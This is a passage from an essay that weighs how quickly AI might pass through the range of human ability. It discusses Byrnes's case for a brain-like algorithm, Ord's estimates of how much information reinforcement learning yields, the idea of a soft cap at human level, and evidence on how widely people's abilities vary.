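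Researchers may also put the parts together in a different order from evolution. Another commenter gave the example of a steam engine. Inventors developed it through cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same could happen to someone who copies the brain region by region. But most machine-learning research is itself a local search, in which researchers try a change, keep it if the results improve, and try another. The steam engine example shows that sudden success is possible, but not that it is likely.

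The same commenter suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental ideas. Evolution then had to supply a larger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher can change one number and buy more processors. In that case, the later innovations on the list would not be obstacles for a machine.

Byrnes's answer depends on where he starts counting. A partial version of the brain's algorithm was useful to an animal if it was slightly better than what its rivals had, but a partial version on a computer has to beat language models to impress anyone. Each of the 20 innovations could have helped some animal, while a program with only the first 17 could still be something nobody would pay for.

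Suppose, for illustration, that each innovation takes ten person-years to find. If the method overtakes language models after 17 of the 20, the remaining three take 30 person-years, which is the top of Byrnes's range. If it overtakes them after eight, 120 person-years remain. If each innovation takes 100 person-years, even one remaining innovation exceeds his range. We can't use the evolutionary argument to determine which of these cases is closest to the truth. It does refute the idea that the brain's algorithm is useless until complete, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on that idea.

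His reply becomes stronger as language models improve, because a new method must then contain more of the innovations before it stands out, which leaves fewer to find afterwards. But he hasn't shown that the method would overtake language models when it has nearly all the innovations rather than half of them. For this he relies on the idea of a simple core, which is what the commenter was questioning.

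The parts could also arrive gradually if companies added them to language models one at a time. Byrnes is sceptical. He thinks the cortex is what matters and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other tricks, such as learning from the difference between expected and actual reward, and use them where they help. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, disagreed. He would have expected the main differences between people and language models to come from those structures, which the models lack entirely, so that general AI would be a language model with some additions. Each addition would then improve a product already in use, and no new method would emerge from obscurity.

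### Mixing in imitation

Even if a method can learn without imitation, its developers may choose to use some. Greenblatt says that practically every kind of AI can benefit from imitation. Human brains imitate less than language models do, but he thinks they would probably perform better if somebody slightly modified their algorithm and used 10^26 operations to train it to imitate the best data. Developers would do the same for an early brain-like AI because it would bring results sooner. The AI would then become useful at a lower level of ability. It would spend longer in the human range because it entered earlier, even if it reached superintelligence on the same date.

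Byrnes replied with his example of the puzzling remark, in which Alice would normally ask Bob what he is talking about. Suppose a module in her brain made her repeat his words by reflex whenever the same situation came up. Byrnes expects this would hinder her learning. She would benefit from being able to think "Bob would say this here", but that is predictive learning rather than imitation. He infers that a new method with imitation mixed in would be no better than a language model and probably worse. By his standard, it would not yet have done anything impressive, so his estimate wouldn't apply to it.

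Greenblatt had something other than the reflex in mind. He pointed out that language models trained on random collections of program code improve in many other contexts, and that people can probably do something similar, mostly unconsciously and with much worse memories. He didn't mind if Byrnes called this prediction, because his question was whether human data would help the method pass more smoothly through the human range. Developers also wouldn't have to feed the data to an unaltered brain algorithm, as long as they found some way to use it.

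Greenblatt has the stronger argument. The module harms Alice because she can't switch it off, but developers can use imitation for the first part of training and then stop, as they did with the original AlphaGo. The extra training of Miłosz and colleagues' chess network suggests that starting with imitation can leave blind spots, which gives Byrnes some support, but the network was still very strong. Byrnes also accepts predictive learning, so even his preferred method could draw heavily on what people have written. That might slow it down too, if people who learn from one another slow down near the level of those they learn from.

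Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt observed that it fits a different scenario from the essay's, whose subtitle includes the phrase "brain in a box in a basement". If the analogy held, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. The analogy also leaves out the many years that Go programs had already spent in the human range.

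People also disagree about how AI would learn a new job, such as running a restaurant. According to Byrnes, people who expect general AI to come from language models usually describe a development project in which engineers gather emails and files from successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant for training. No human restaurateur has ever needed that, and the data may be expensive or may not exist. He expects a brain-like AI to work the job out for itself, just as a person with an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours without anyone redesigning the person's brain.

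Greenblatt thinks it matters little for takeoff whether AI learns each job unaided or needs a development project for it, as long as the projects are quick and cheap. He says people would also benefit from preparing training material for themselves, especially if one person could learn a skill and pass it on to many copies. That is true, but the projects may not all be quick and cheap. If each job needs its own project, AI has to cross the range of human ability separately for each job, and the slow or impossible projects hold back overall progress. An AI that can learn any job unaided may cross many of those ranges at once.

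### New paradigms in 2026

Byrnes returns to this theme in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). A continual learner keeps changing as it works, whereas developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it. To imitate a person who keeps learning for years, a program would have to reproduce the changes that learning makes in that person. Byrnes argues that it could do so only by running a learning algorithm, in which case it would be learning rather than imitating. If engineers wrote software that repeatedly collected new data and retrained the model, the learning would come from that software. He leaves open whether such a system could work, though he doesn't believe that developers can turn the later stages of language-model training into a real continual learner.

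One critic long held a similar view but found that it made his forecasts worse. He now leans towards thinking that fairly small changes will be enough, such as retraining a model from time to time on its own reasoning. If he is right, language models could gradually become continual learners, and the new method would not appear suddenly.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made a point more favourable to Byrnes. Nobody would employ an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person and had to be shown a task 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten. A continual learner might therefore improve a great deal before it was useful at work, and the first one that people bought would already learn about as well as they do.

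The reader was commenting on Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander argues against people who think general AI must be far off because it needs a new *paradigm*, or basic type of method. To estimate when one might arrive, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. The transformer networks behind language models were nine years old, which gives even odds of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years for his new method. Several readers objected that Lindy's law depends heavily on when you apply it. In 2018, it would have given even odds of a successor to the transformer within a year.

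Alexander thinks a new paradigm will most likely start wherever language models stop improving, "going at the same rate", which bears more directly on how long AI would take to pass through the human range. He argues that in the past, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue after the old ones could no longer turn more computation into better results. In his view, the leading laboratories won't risk a switch while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would resume.

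Byrnes had already rejected this kind of extrapolation in 2025. He noted that the curve of performance against computation differs even among known types of network, so he does not think the curves for language models can be used to predict the curve for a very different algorithm.

The level at which a new method starts is a separate question from how fast it then improves, and Alexander and Byrnes nearly agree on the level. As a commenter in a related discussion suggested, new approaches tend to be very bad at first, people tinker with prototypes, and the technology reaches the market once it is marginally better than the old one. Progress then looks continuous to outsiders even though the method has changed. Byrnes starts from the first thing a new method does that language models can't, which is at much the same level.

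We can infer little from this about the speed afterwards, and one of Alexander's own observations is evidence against the rate staying the same. He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. They have now done so, and a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly have enough computation for models the size of a human brain. If the method were also more efficient than language models, it could improve much faster than they did, at least until it was using all the available machines.

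Byrnes and Alexander both expect it to be hard for other methods to get attention while language models keep improving. But *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a report from the AI news site Transformer, describes large investments in alternatives, including pure reinforcement learning. Researchers with that much money can run an inefficient version of their method on a big cluster as soon as it seems promising, as Greenblatt predicts, instead of waiting until it is efficient enough for a gaming graphics card. The method is therefore less likely to stay obscure until it is nearly complete.

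### The premises that carry the disagreement

Greenblatt says his forecast of a slower takeoff depends little on whether language models can become superintelligent, and he accepts that AI could go well beyond human level. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much research remains once a new method has overtaken language models, and how much computation the method needs at that point.

A small group could pass through human-level ability within months only if little research remained and each experiment needed little compute. Suppose that only 30 person-years of research remain, but each serious experiment fills one of the largest data centres. Ten researchers could do the thinking in three years, but they might wait much longer for computer time. If instead experiments need little compute and 3,000 person-years remain, a thousand researchers might finish in three years if they could divide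 the work, but the field would be large and well known long before they finished.

Byrnes derives both low figures largely from his view of the cortex, so they are likely to be either both right or both wrong. If the brain's advantage consists of several innovations that are each hard to find, the first impressive system will probably lack some of them, and more research will remain after it. The brain's existence shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not how far along researchers will be when their version first beats a language model.

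## Copying what people know and discovering what they do not

If Byrnes is right, the first brain-like system to outdo language models would already have nearly the whole algorithm, but it would still have almost everything to learn, much of it from people. It could read textbooks, watch surgeons and ask questions, all by predictive learning. Its progress could be fast for as long as people had something to teach it, but after that it would have to find things out for itself.

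### Learning from others and the soft cap

The commenter who proposed the 20 innovations raised this difficulty in the same reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. The commenter wrote that humans' learning from one another, whether we call it imitation or prediction, may slow down near human level for some of the same reasons that imitation does. For example, an apprentice improves quickly under a master, but more slowly once the master has nothing left to show her.

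Another commenter had made a fuller version of the argument under *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen*, a 2024 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. This commenter expected AI to meet a "soft cap" at roughly human ability, beyond which every further gain is much harder. Learning calculus, which plenty of 12-year-olds can do, is far easier than inventing it. Human language combines what people have found out by observing the world in many different ways, so a system that learns from text gets much of its picture of the world with little effort. To go further, it has to observe the world itself, which takes far more data for each thing learned.

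In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects language models to improve more slowly once they reach the top of the human range, where they can no longer copy our best techniques. He compares them to a poor country catching up with rich ones, whose economy grows fast while it adopts what others have already developed and more slowly once it reaches the frontier.

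Where a learner slows down depends on how much the best people can pass on. Mathematicians publish their proofs, so a system that read everything might get close to the best of them before it ran out of material. It would then slow down at the very top of the human range or above it. That would delay superintelligence, but it would hardly be a long plateau between ordinary and outstanding ability. An outstanding negotiator can't write down most of what she does well, so a system learning from negotiators would run out of material lower down, perhaps at the level of a competent professional. It would then have to rediscover what the best negotiators had worked out over hundreds of deals. If the argument is right, we should expect a long plateau mainly in fields like negotiation.

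The comparison with people may also exaggerate the slowdown. A scientist who reaches the frontier of her field at 30 has a few decades left to extend it, and her students have to learn the field from the beginning. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the limits of AI, describes cultural evolution as ordinary individual learning plus copying, which preserves what a person learned after she dies. An AI system that reached the frontier would not have to stop after a few decades, and its successors could start from its parameters instead of learning everything again.

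Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he disagreed that learning from human text leads only to human ability. He argued that a good enough model of people could work out what someone with far greater insight than any real person would do. The soft-cap commenter replied that our use of language comes nowhere near capturing all of reality. The person Sutskever imagined could draw conclusions that everyone else had missed, perhaps a great many, but couldn't deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has run unless existing knowledge already implied it.

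Byrnes imagines an AI that moves from learning to discovery in a single day. It spends the day, which for so fast a system amounts to months or years of thinking, reading about cryptocurrency and playing with the code, and by the end it understands the subject better than any expert in the world. The reading would bring it to the experts' level, and playing with the code would take it further. Experiments in this subject are quick, though, because a program runs within seconds and its author can see at once whether it works. An AI studying ageing to surpass the biologists could read just as fast, but its experiments would be slowed by the time mice take to age.

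### What a pass or a fail can teach

Discovery is also expensive when each try ends in nothing more than a pass or a fail. If the learner succeeds with probability *p*, the result of one attempt gives it on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. At *p* = 0.5 this comes to exactly 1 bit, which is the maximum. At 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, at 0.01 it is 0.08, and at 0.001 only about 0.011. A learner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore gets about 11 bits from all thousand of them together, little more than it takes to pick one item out of a thousand.

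The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the learner nearly always gets right teaches it just as little. Ord points out that this could be a problem for companies that need their systems to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. But an imitator gets a signal at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. Ord puts the maximum at about 16 bits, since a model must pick the right token out of 50,000 to 100,000. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Late in training, when the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, he estimates about 3 bits remain. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and again gets about 3 bits per token.

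He then makes the same estimate for reinforcement learning. The model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, used up to 32,000 tokens on a problem. If a typical attempt takes 10,000 tokens and ends in a pass or a fail, the model gets less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens on tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model completed about half the time in 2025. That would mean reinforcement learning on such tasks offers around a millionth as much information per unit of computation as training on text.

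Suppose a model reads a 1,000-token worked solution in a textbook and learns up to 3 bits per token, or 3,000 bits in total. To learn as much from pass/fail results alone, it would need at least 3,000 attempts at tasks it completes half the time, or at least about 260,000 attempts at tasks it completes once in a thousand tries. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, those 260,000 attempts would take 2.6 billion tokens, compared with 1,000 for reading the solution.

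### Why the count of bits can mislead

Most of those 3,000 bits are about wording. Ord accepts that bits differ in value. His example is a hasty comment on a discussion board, whose exact phrasing is of little use to anyone. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant. If a thousand bits of phrasing are worth one bit about success, a factor of a million shrinks to a thousand. Ord also stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a system could learn, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning.

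Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Where a task allows it, they can give credit for partial success. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Developers can also make the tasks harder as the learner improves so that its chance of success stays near one half, which self-play does automatically.

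Learned value estimates also help. A chess program that estimates its chance of winning after every move can identify a bad move as soon as the estimate falls, before the game ends. The estimates come from the results of earlier games, so they add no outside information, but they let the program reuse each result across many positions. AlphaZero also searched ahead from every position and trained its network to choose the moves that the search favoured. The rules of chess already determine which move is best, so a program can learn a lot by computing, even if the results of games provide few bits of information. A drug's side effects don't follow from any rules we know, so somebody has to observe them.

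Ord counts only the reward, which may be a small part of what a brain-like learner can learn from an attempt. A robot that drops a cup gets one failing mark, but it also sees how the cup slipped. A programmer whose code fails also gets an error message. If the learner predicts what it will observe, as Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to do, it can learn from every moment of even a failed attempt. People evidently learn a lot this way. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from the blog Second Thoughts, points out that a teenager needs much less practice to learn to drive than a self-driving car does. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the teenager has already spent years watching the world, but it does suggest that present methods leave much of the information in experience unused.

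Even where the shortage of information is real, it doesn't necessarily cause a plateau. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that language models need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation spent thinking about each answer, and he attributes this partly to the scarcity of information. A commenter objected that a constant 10,000-fold handicap only shifts the curve of performance against orders of magnitude of computation, so the learner starts four orders of magnitude behind but improves at the same rate. For the curve to become flatter, each unit of computation would have to yield less and less information as training went on.

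Ord replied that this may be what happens, because attempts get longer. He cited figures suggesting that a model's answers had grown by about one token per attempt. If the *n*th attempt takes *n* tokens, then *N* attempts take about *N*²/2 tokens and yield at most *N* bits. The bits therefore grow only with the square root of the computation, so a hundred times as much computation yields ten times as many bits. He agreed that longer attempts couldn't account for the whole effect. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) also objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

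Ord's argument thus gives a reason to expect slower progress on tasks that keep getting longer. It gives much less reason to expect slower progress on tasks of a fixed length, and Ord does not expect it there. He writes that reinforcement learning on a narrow task can go straight through the human range "without even a kink in the learning curve", as it did in DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari video games. The result of a Go game provides only about one bit of information, but the program could play millions of games against an evenly matched opponent and was given the rules.

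Ord expects breadth to suffer. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari system would use what it learned from one game in the next, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program played better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Models trained on text, by contrast, picked up thousands of unplanned skills for every one their developers had in mind. If Ord is right, a method that learns mainly from scores could cross the human range quickly on the task it was practising and make little progress on others. General ability would then take a long time because there are so many tasks, each needing its own practice. This was his hypothesis about language models in 2025, and it needn't hold for an algorithm that, like the human brain, carries over more of what it learns from one task to the next.

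### Slow experiments and answers nobody can check

Some feedback takes a long time to get, however cleverly the learner uses it. A crop trial takes a season. It may take five years to find out whether a new company succeeds, and by then the market has changed, so the lesson is partly out of date. Faster chips shorten the thinking between trials but not the trials themselves.

The difficulty grows as tasks get longer. Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, asks what will happen when developers train models to manage month-long projects independently, and remarks that one bit of learning per month is slow. A system that works on one project at a time and succeeds half the time would get 12 bits a year. A beginner would get less, because most of its attempts would fail.

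Other questions have no score, or none that anyone trusts. Economists may still disagree in 20 years about whether a government was right to raise interest rates last spring. Developers can ask human judges to score the answers, but the system then learns to produce what the judges approve of. Its training becomes least reliable where it starts to understand more than the judges do, because they can't tell a deep answer from one that is merely plausible. This brings back a limit near human level, though not necessarily one as strict as the limit on imitation. Judges can often recognise a better argument than they could have thought of themselves, just as most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one.

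One commenter who discussed these costs in another thread expected AI to need more expensive data to surpass the best humans than to catch up with them, but didn't expect this to slow AI much. The commenter reasoned that AI will help produce more data and computing power at about the same time as data becomes harder to get. That is plausible for data that machines can generate, but less so for data that can only be obtained by waiting.

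### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, see the exhaustion of human knowledge as a reason to change how AI learns, not to expect slower progress. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) they grant that human data gave language models their remarkable breadth. They open by noting that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illnesses and summarise legal documents (a reader's *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)). But they think this source is nearly exhausted in mathematics, programming and science, and that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people have written. Amii, the Canadian institute that hosted Sutton's talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), summarises the remedy as AI that learns from its own interactions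 and observations. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Silver and Sutton describe such AI as the path to superhuman intelligence.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. It started from about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more by working with the proof checker. The checker can verify a proof without having a correct one to compare it with, so the system can learn from theorems that nobody has proved. Because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it shows how far a system can progress beyond human examples in a field where a computer can easily check the answers, rather than how it would do without those examples.

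Learners can also make discoveries without human examples to copy. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed to a 2017 experiment in which Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents in a shared environment, without any human language. The agents began to exchange symbols with recognisable meanings, though these were far from a language in which one could explain calculus.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the world instead of from human judges. They suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material might learn from measurements in a simulator, and that one working against global warming might learn from the level of carbon dioxide in the air. An accurate simulator could test a material in minutes, while the atmosphere responds to a policy over years and is also affected by everyone else's policies. Speed also varies among the three sources of reward that a commenter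 on *Foom & Doom 1* offered as ways past human knowledge: the proof checker Lean, the economy and nature. All three can reward an answer that no human knows, but only Lean does so in seconds.

A simulator can replace a slow experiment if people already understand the process well enough to program it. But the customers in Byrnes's example of a simulated restaurant would behave the way its designers believe customers behave, and an agent that practised there might become very good at serving customers unlike real ones. Somebody would have to open a real restaurant to find and correct the simulator's errors.

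Better learning algorithms could reduce the feedback needed for each discovery. Silver has said in an interview that DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover a reinforcement learning algorithm that outperformed the ones people had designed over the years. Researchers can find such improvements easily because they can test algorithms on simulated tasks. The improvements would let a system learn more from each crop trial, but would not make the crops grow faster.

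### Many copies that share what they learn

*The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Patel's complaint that most people think about how clever a single AI will be and overlook what many could do together. Besides the copying and merging that Byrnes describes, Patel mentions distilling, or training one model on another's output. A person who discovers something has to write it up, and her readers have to study it. But once one copy of an AI has made a discovery, its developers can pass it on to every other copy with little effort, so each discovery has to be made only once.

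This is a good answer to part of the soft-cap argument. Someone raised a version of it with the commenter who proposed the cap, suggesting running 1,000 imitations of brilliant machine-learning researchers. The commenter conceded that this would probably happen at some point and would take AI far beyond human ability, but still expected the cap to slow progress a lot. The copies would be expensive to run and would have to keep running to produce new results, and progress might be limited by a shortage of observations rather than researchers.

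Copies help most when they can make their attempts at the same time. Ten thousand copies that each spend a month on a different project could get up to 10,000 bits in that time, while one copy would get a single bit. But if each round of projects has to build on the results of the last, 50 rounds still take more than four years. The copies would also compete for equipment. A commenter in a related discussion, citing Sutskever, argued that even progress in AI research depends less on engineers' hours than on the computing power to run big experiments quickly. Without extra machines, the copies could do little more than help choose better experiments.

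### Where progress should slow

The difficulty of discovery leads to a more specific forecast than either side makes in the dispute over *Foom & Doom 1*. An AI that doesn't imitate should slow down sharply near the point where human teaching ends in fields where feedback is scarce, such as running a company or treating chronic illness. It should slow down little or not at all in fields where feedback is easy to get, such as formal mathematics, board games and much of programming.

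If instead the human range is simply wide, crossing it should require computation to grow by many orders of magnitude, even in Go, where a program can play as many games as its owners can pay for. If Byrnes is right about the brain's algorithm, progress should slow little in either group once the method has overtaken language models, apart from the time everyone has to spend waiting for experiments.

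Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because developers have put more effort into some fields than others. One commenter noted that language models are unusually good at programming partly because companies have tried harder to train them for it, and partly because the feedback is faster. A cleaner test would vary only the feedback within one field. Researchers could train the same system on the same theorems three times, running the proof checker after every step in the first run, only at the end of each proof in the second, and only once every thousand attempts in the third. If feedback is what limits discovery, the three runs should improve at similar rates while there are human proofs to learn from, and diverge when those run out.

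## How far apart ordinary and outstanding people are

If the human range is wide, even a system with plenty of feedback will take a long time to cross it. Yudkowsky's diagram puts the village idiot right next to Einstein, which implies that the range is very narrow. The argument is that all human brains are nearly identical anatomically, so little engineering separates an ordinary mind from an outstanding one, and AI developers who build the first will very soon build the second. Some people add that the gap in performance is small too, and looks large only because we spend our lives comparing ourselves with one another. Yudkowsky writes in *My Childhood Role Model* that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot.

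### What similar brains imply

Yudkowsky supported the premise that people's brains are much alike by listing structures that all people share. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, who thought Yudkowsky had understated his point, noted that mice have the same structures. If sharing them meant that little engineering was left to do, AI should also go from a mouse's ability to Einstein's very quickly, which is far more than the argument is meant to prove. People's brains are surely much more like one another than like a mouse's when compared in finer detail, so the premise still holds, but the list of structures doesn't establish it.

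Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) accepts that human brains are similar, but disputes that an AI would therefore need little engineering to get from ordinary to outstanding human ability. Grace argues that the smartest people may just have better specimens of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some go several hundred miles an hour, while others barely move because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Someone building her own car sees them and concludes that once hers reaches two miles an hour, it will soon go as fast as a rocket. But a slow rocket car already has nearly all the design of a fast one and a mechanic could repair it in an afternoon, whereas the home-made car might need two centuries of invention.

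Grace's other example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI outperformed dead people years ago, but that did not help predict when it would outperform living people. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace agreed, since her point was that brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes them intelligent.

The commenter also asked whether computers might quickly become better specimens of a given design. Grace doubted it, because the leading AI is the best that anyone has built, and it would be strange if such a large field had an excellent design but only broken examples of it. This is less certain for a new method like the one Byrnes expects. Its first version could easily contain a bug or a badly chosen setting, and fixing that might bring a sudden improvement. The system would then resemble the broken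 rocket car, but only if its developers had already found nearly the whole design, which Byrnes has to assume anyway.

### Ten times, fifty times or twice

Differences in people's performance are easier to check. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, the research project Grace writes for, collects evidence that these differences are large. The top researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programmers reportedly differ tenfold in performance. The fastest runners are twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. On most tasks, some people fail completely. AI Impacts suggests that the distance from mediocre to genius may be many times larger than the whole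 range below mediocre.

The figure for researchers comes from William Shockley's *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). The paper's summary goes further, reporting that some people publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a much bigger difference than in simpler acts such as running a mile or speaking. But paper counts are awkward for such comparisons, because there is no finite ratio between someone who has published and someone who hasn't. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) shows a typical distribution from such laboratories, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years.

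The evidence on programmers is weaker still. In 1967 Grant and Sackman published a ratio of 28 to 1, which Prechelt calls incorrect in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999). *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) looks at later data on how long people took to write a program. Among those who used Java, the fastest took 3.8 hours and the slowest 63, a ratio of 17. But the programmer a quarter of the way down the list from fastest to slowest took 7.25 hours, and the one three-quarters of the way down took 18.5, a ratio of only 2.55.

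The spread is wider among the slow programmers than among the fast ones. The fastest programmer was 1.9 times as fast as the one a quarter of the way down, while the one three-quarters of the way down was 3.4 times as fast as the slowest. The median programmer must have taken between 7.25 and 18.5 hours, so the best was two to five times as fast as the median. An AI at the median would have to speed up by only that much to match the best, not by the full factor of 17 between slowest and fastest. Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, which summarises an article from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, also attributes much of the variation to a few very poor performers. Some of the variation arises because the same person gets more done on some days than on others.

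AI Impacts also acknowledges that most people who become researchers or enter the Putnam were above average to begin with, so comparisons within a field understate the range of the whole population. It adds that some of the gap may come from training or from qualities such as persistence, in which case the gap exaggerates how much brains differ.

Wechsler (1935), in *The Range of Human Capacities*, concluded nearly the opposite, that people differ less than we usually believe. David Wechsler, a psychologist who later devised widely used intelligence tests, gathered about ninety sets of measurements and compared the 2nd-lowest person in every 1,000 with the 999th. Stephenson's review, also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, gives some of the ratios: 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning test. Wechsler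 thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that this slight advantage produces vastly more and better work.

### How the scale produces both results

Wechsler compared a capacity to the volume of a container. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* rejects the conclusion he drew from this about intelligence. We can say that one jug holds twice as much as another because volume has a true zero. IQ has no true zero, so the ratio between two scores depends on the average that the test's publishers choose. Publishers of modern tests set the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so people 3 SD above and below the average score 145 and 55, a ratio of 2.6. With an average of 1,000 and the same SD, they would score 1,045 and 955, a ratio of 1.09.

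Stephenson used an entrance test at University College London to make a related objection. The second-lowest and second-highest candidates in a thousand scored about 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought examiners could raise this ratio as far as they liked by adding questions and time, because able candidates would keep answering while the weakest would gain almost nothing. He accepted Wechsler's small ratios for physical traits but expected larger ones for mental abilities.

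The ratio also grows when a result depends on several capacities. To publish a paper, a scientist needs a good problem, the skill to investigate it and the patience to write it up. Suppose that output is the product of *k* such capacities, that each has a ratio of *r* between Wechsler's extremes, and that they vary independently, with logarithms that follow a bell curve. The ratio for output is then

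*r*^√*k*.

If *r* is 2.5, four capacities give a ratio of about 6 and nine give about 16. Reaching Shockley's fiftyfold difference takes about 18 capacities, because someone who is outstanding in one is rarely outstanding in all of them. If the capacities were perfectly correlated, the ratio would be *r*^*k*, and little more than four would be enough. Real abilities are partly correlated, so the number needed should be between these two.

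Small differences in capacity are therefore compatible with large differences in output. This weakens the argument that a fiftyfold range in output implies a long plateau. If developers could improve all of a system's capacities at once, improving each by a factor of 2.5 might raise its output from that of the least productive scientist to that of the most productive. But if a single capacity lagged, output would stay low, however good the others became.

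The choice between adding and multiplying matters just as much for estimates based on the brain. In the LessWrong post *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tickybob (2025) tried to express the whole human range in neurons. The number of neurons in the cortex varies with an SD of up to 17 per cent, and brain volume accounts for at least 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests. For neurons to account for all of that variance, their SD would have to be √20 (4.47) times as large, or 76 per cent. The most intelligent of ten billion people would be about 6.5 SD above the median. Adding 0.76 for each SD gives that person 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six, times the median number of "effective neurons".

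The post calls this a toy model, and it breaks down at the lower end. Anyone more than 1.3 SD below the average, nearly one person in ten, would have fewer than zero effective neurons. A commenter suggested that the factors behind intelligence might multiply rather than add. If each step multiplies the number of neurons by 1.17, the same calculation gives nearly 100 times the median instead of six times. We can't use test scores to decide which version is right because, as another commenter pointed out, publishers rescale them to fit the conventional bell curve.

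### Harmful mutations

Faults like the broken fuel tank occur in people too. Each generation is born with new mutations, and many of those that affect the brain make it work slightly worse. Natural selection removes them over time, because people who carry more of them tend to have fewer descendants, but new ones keep appearing.

In the simplest model, a child has on average *U* new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and each reduces the expected number of the carrier's surviving offspring by a fraction *s*. The population settles where selection removes mutations as fast as they arise, at an average of *U*/*s* per person. The number varies between people with an SD of √(*U*/*s*). If each mutation lowers ability by an amount *d*, the SD of ability is

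*d*√(*U*/*s*).

With invented values of *U* = 1 and *s* = 0.01, the average person would carry 100 of these mutations, with an SD of 10. Someone 4.5 SD above the average in ability would still carry 55, and a person with none would be 10 SD above it. People would differ a great deal, and even the most able would be impaired by dozens of mutations.

The formula includes the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm that a mutation does, but not the difficulty of designing a better brain. As AI Impacts puts it, you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* illustrates this with 100 identical machines that make widgets. If someone breaks a different part in each, some will stop, others will slow down or fail occasionally,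 and a few will work as before, although all 100 still have almost the same design.

We would see wide variation among people whether brains were easy or hard to improve, so that variation is weak evidence of how much work it will take to turn an ordinary AI into an outstanding one. Yudkowsky can't infer from the similarity of brains that a little more work will be enough, nor can his opponents infer from the gap between ordinary and outstanding people that the work will take long.

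Grace allows that the variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person. Biologists might also discover more informative causes of variation. For instance, if people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, AI Impacts would take this as a sign that scaling up an AI has large effects. If recent changes in the brain's architecture were quickly making people smarter, that would suggest such changes aren't very hard to find.

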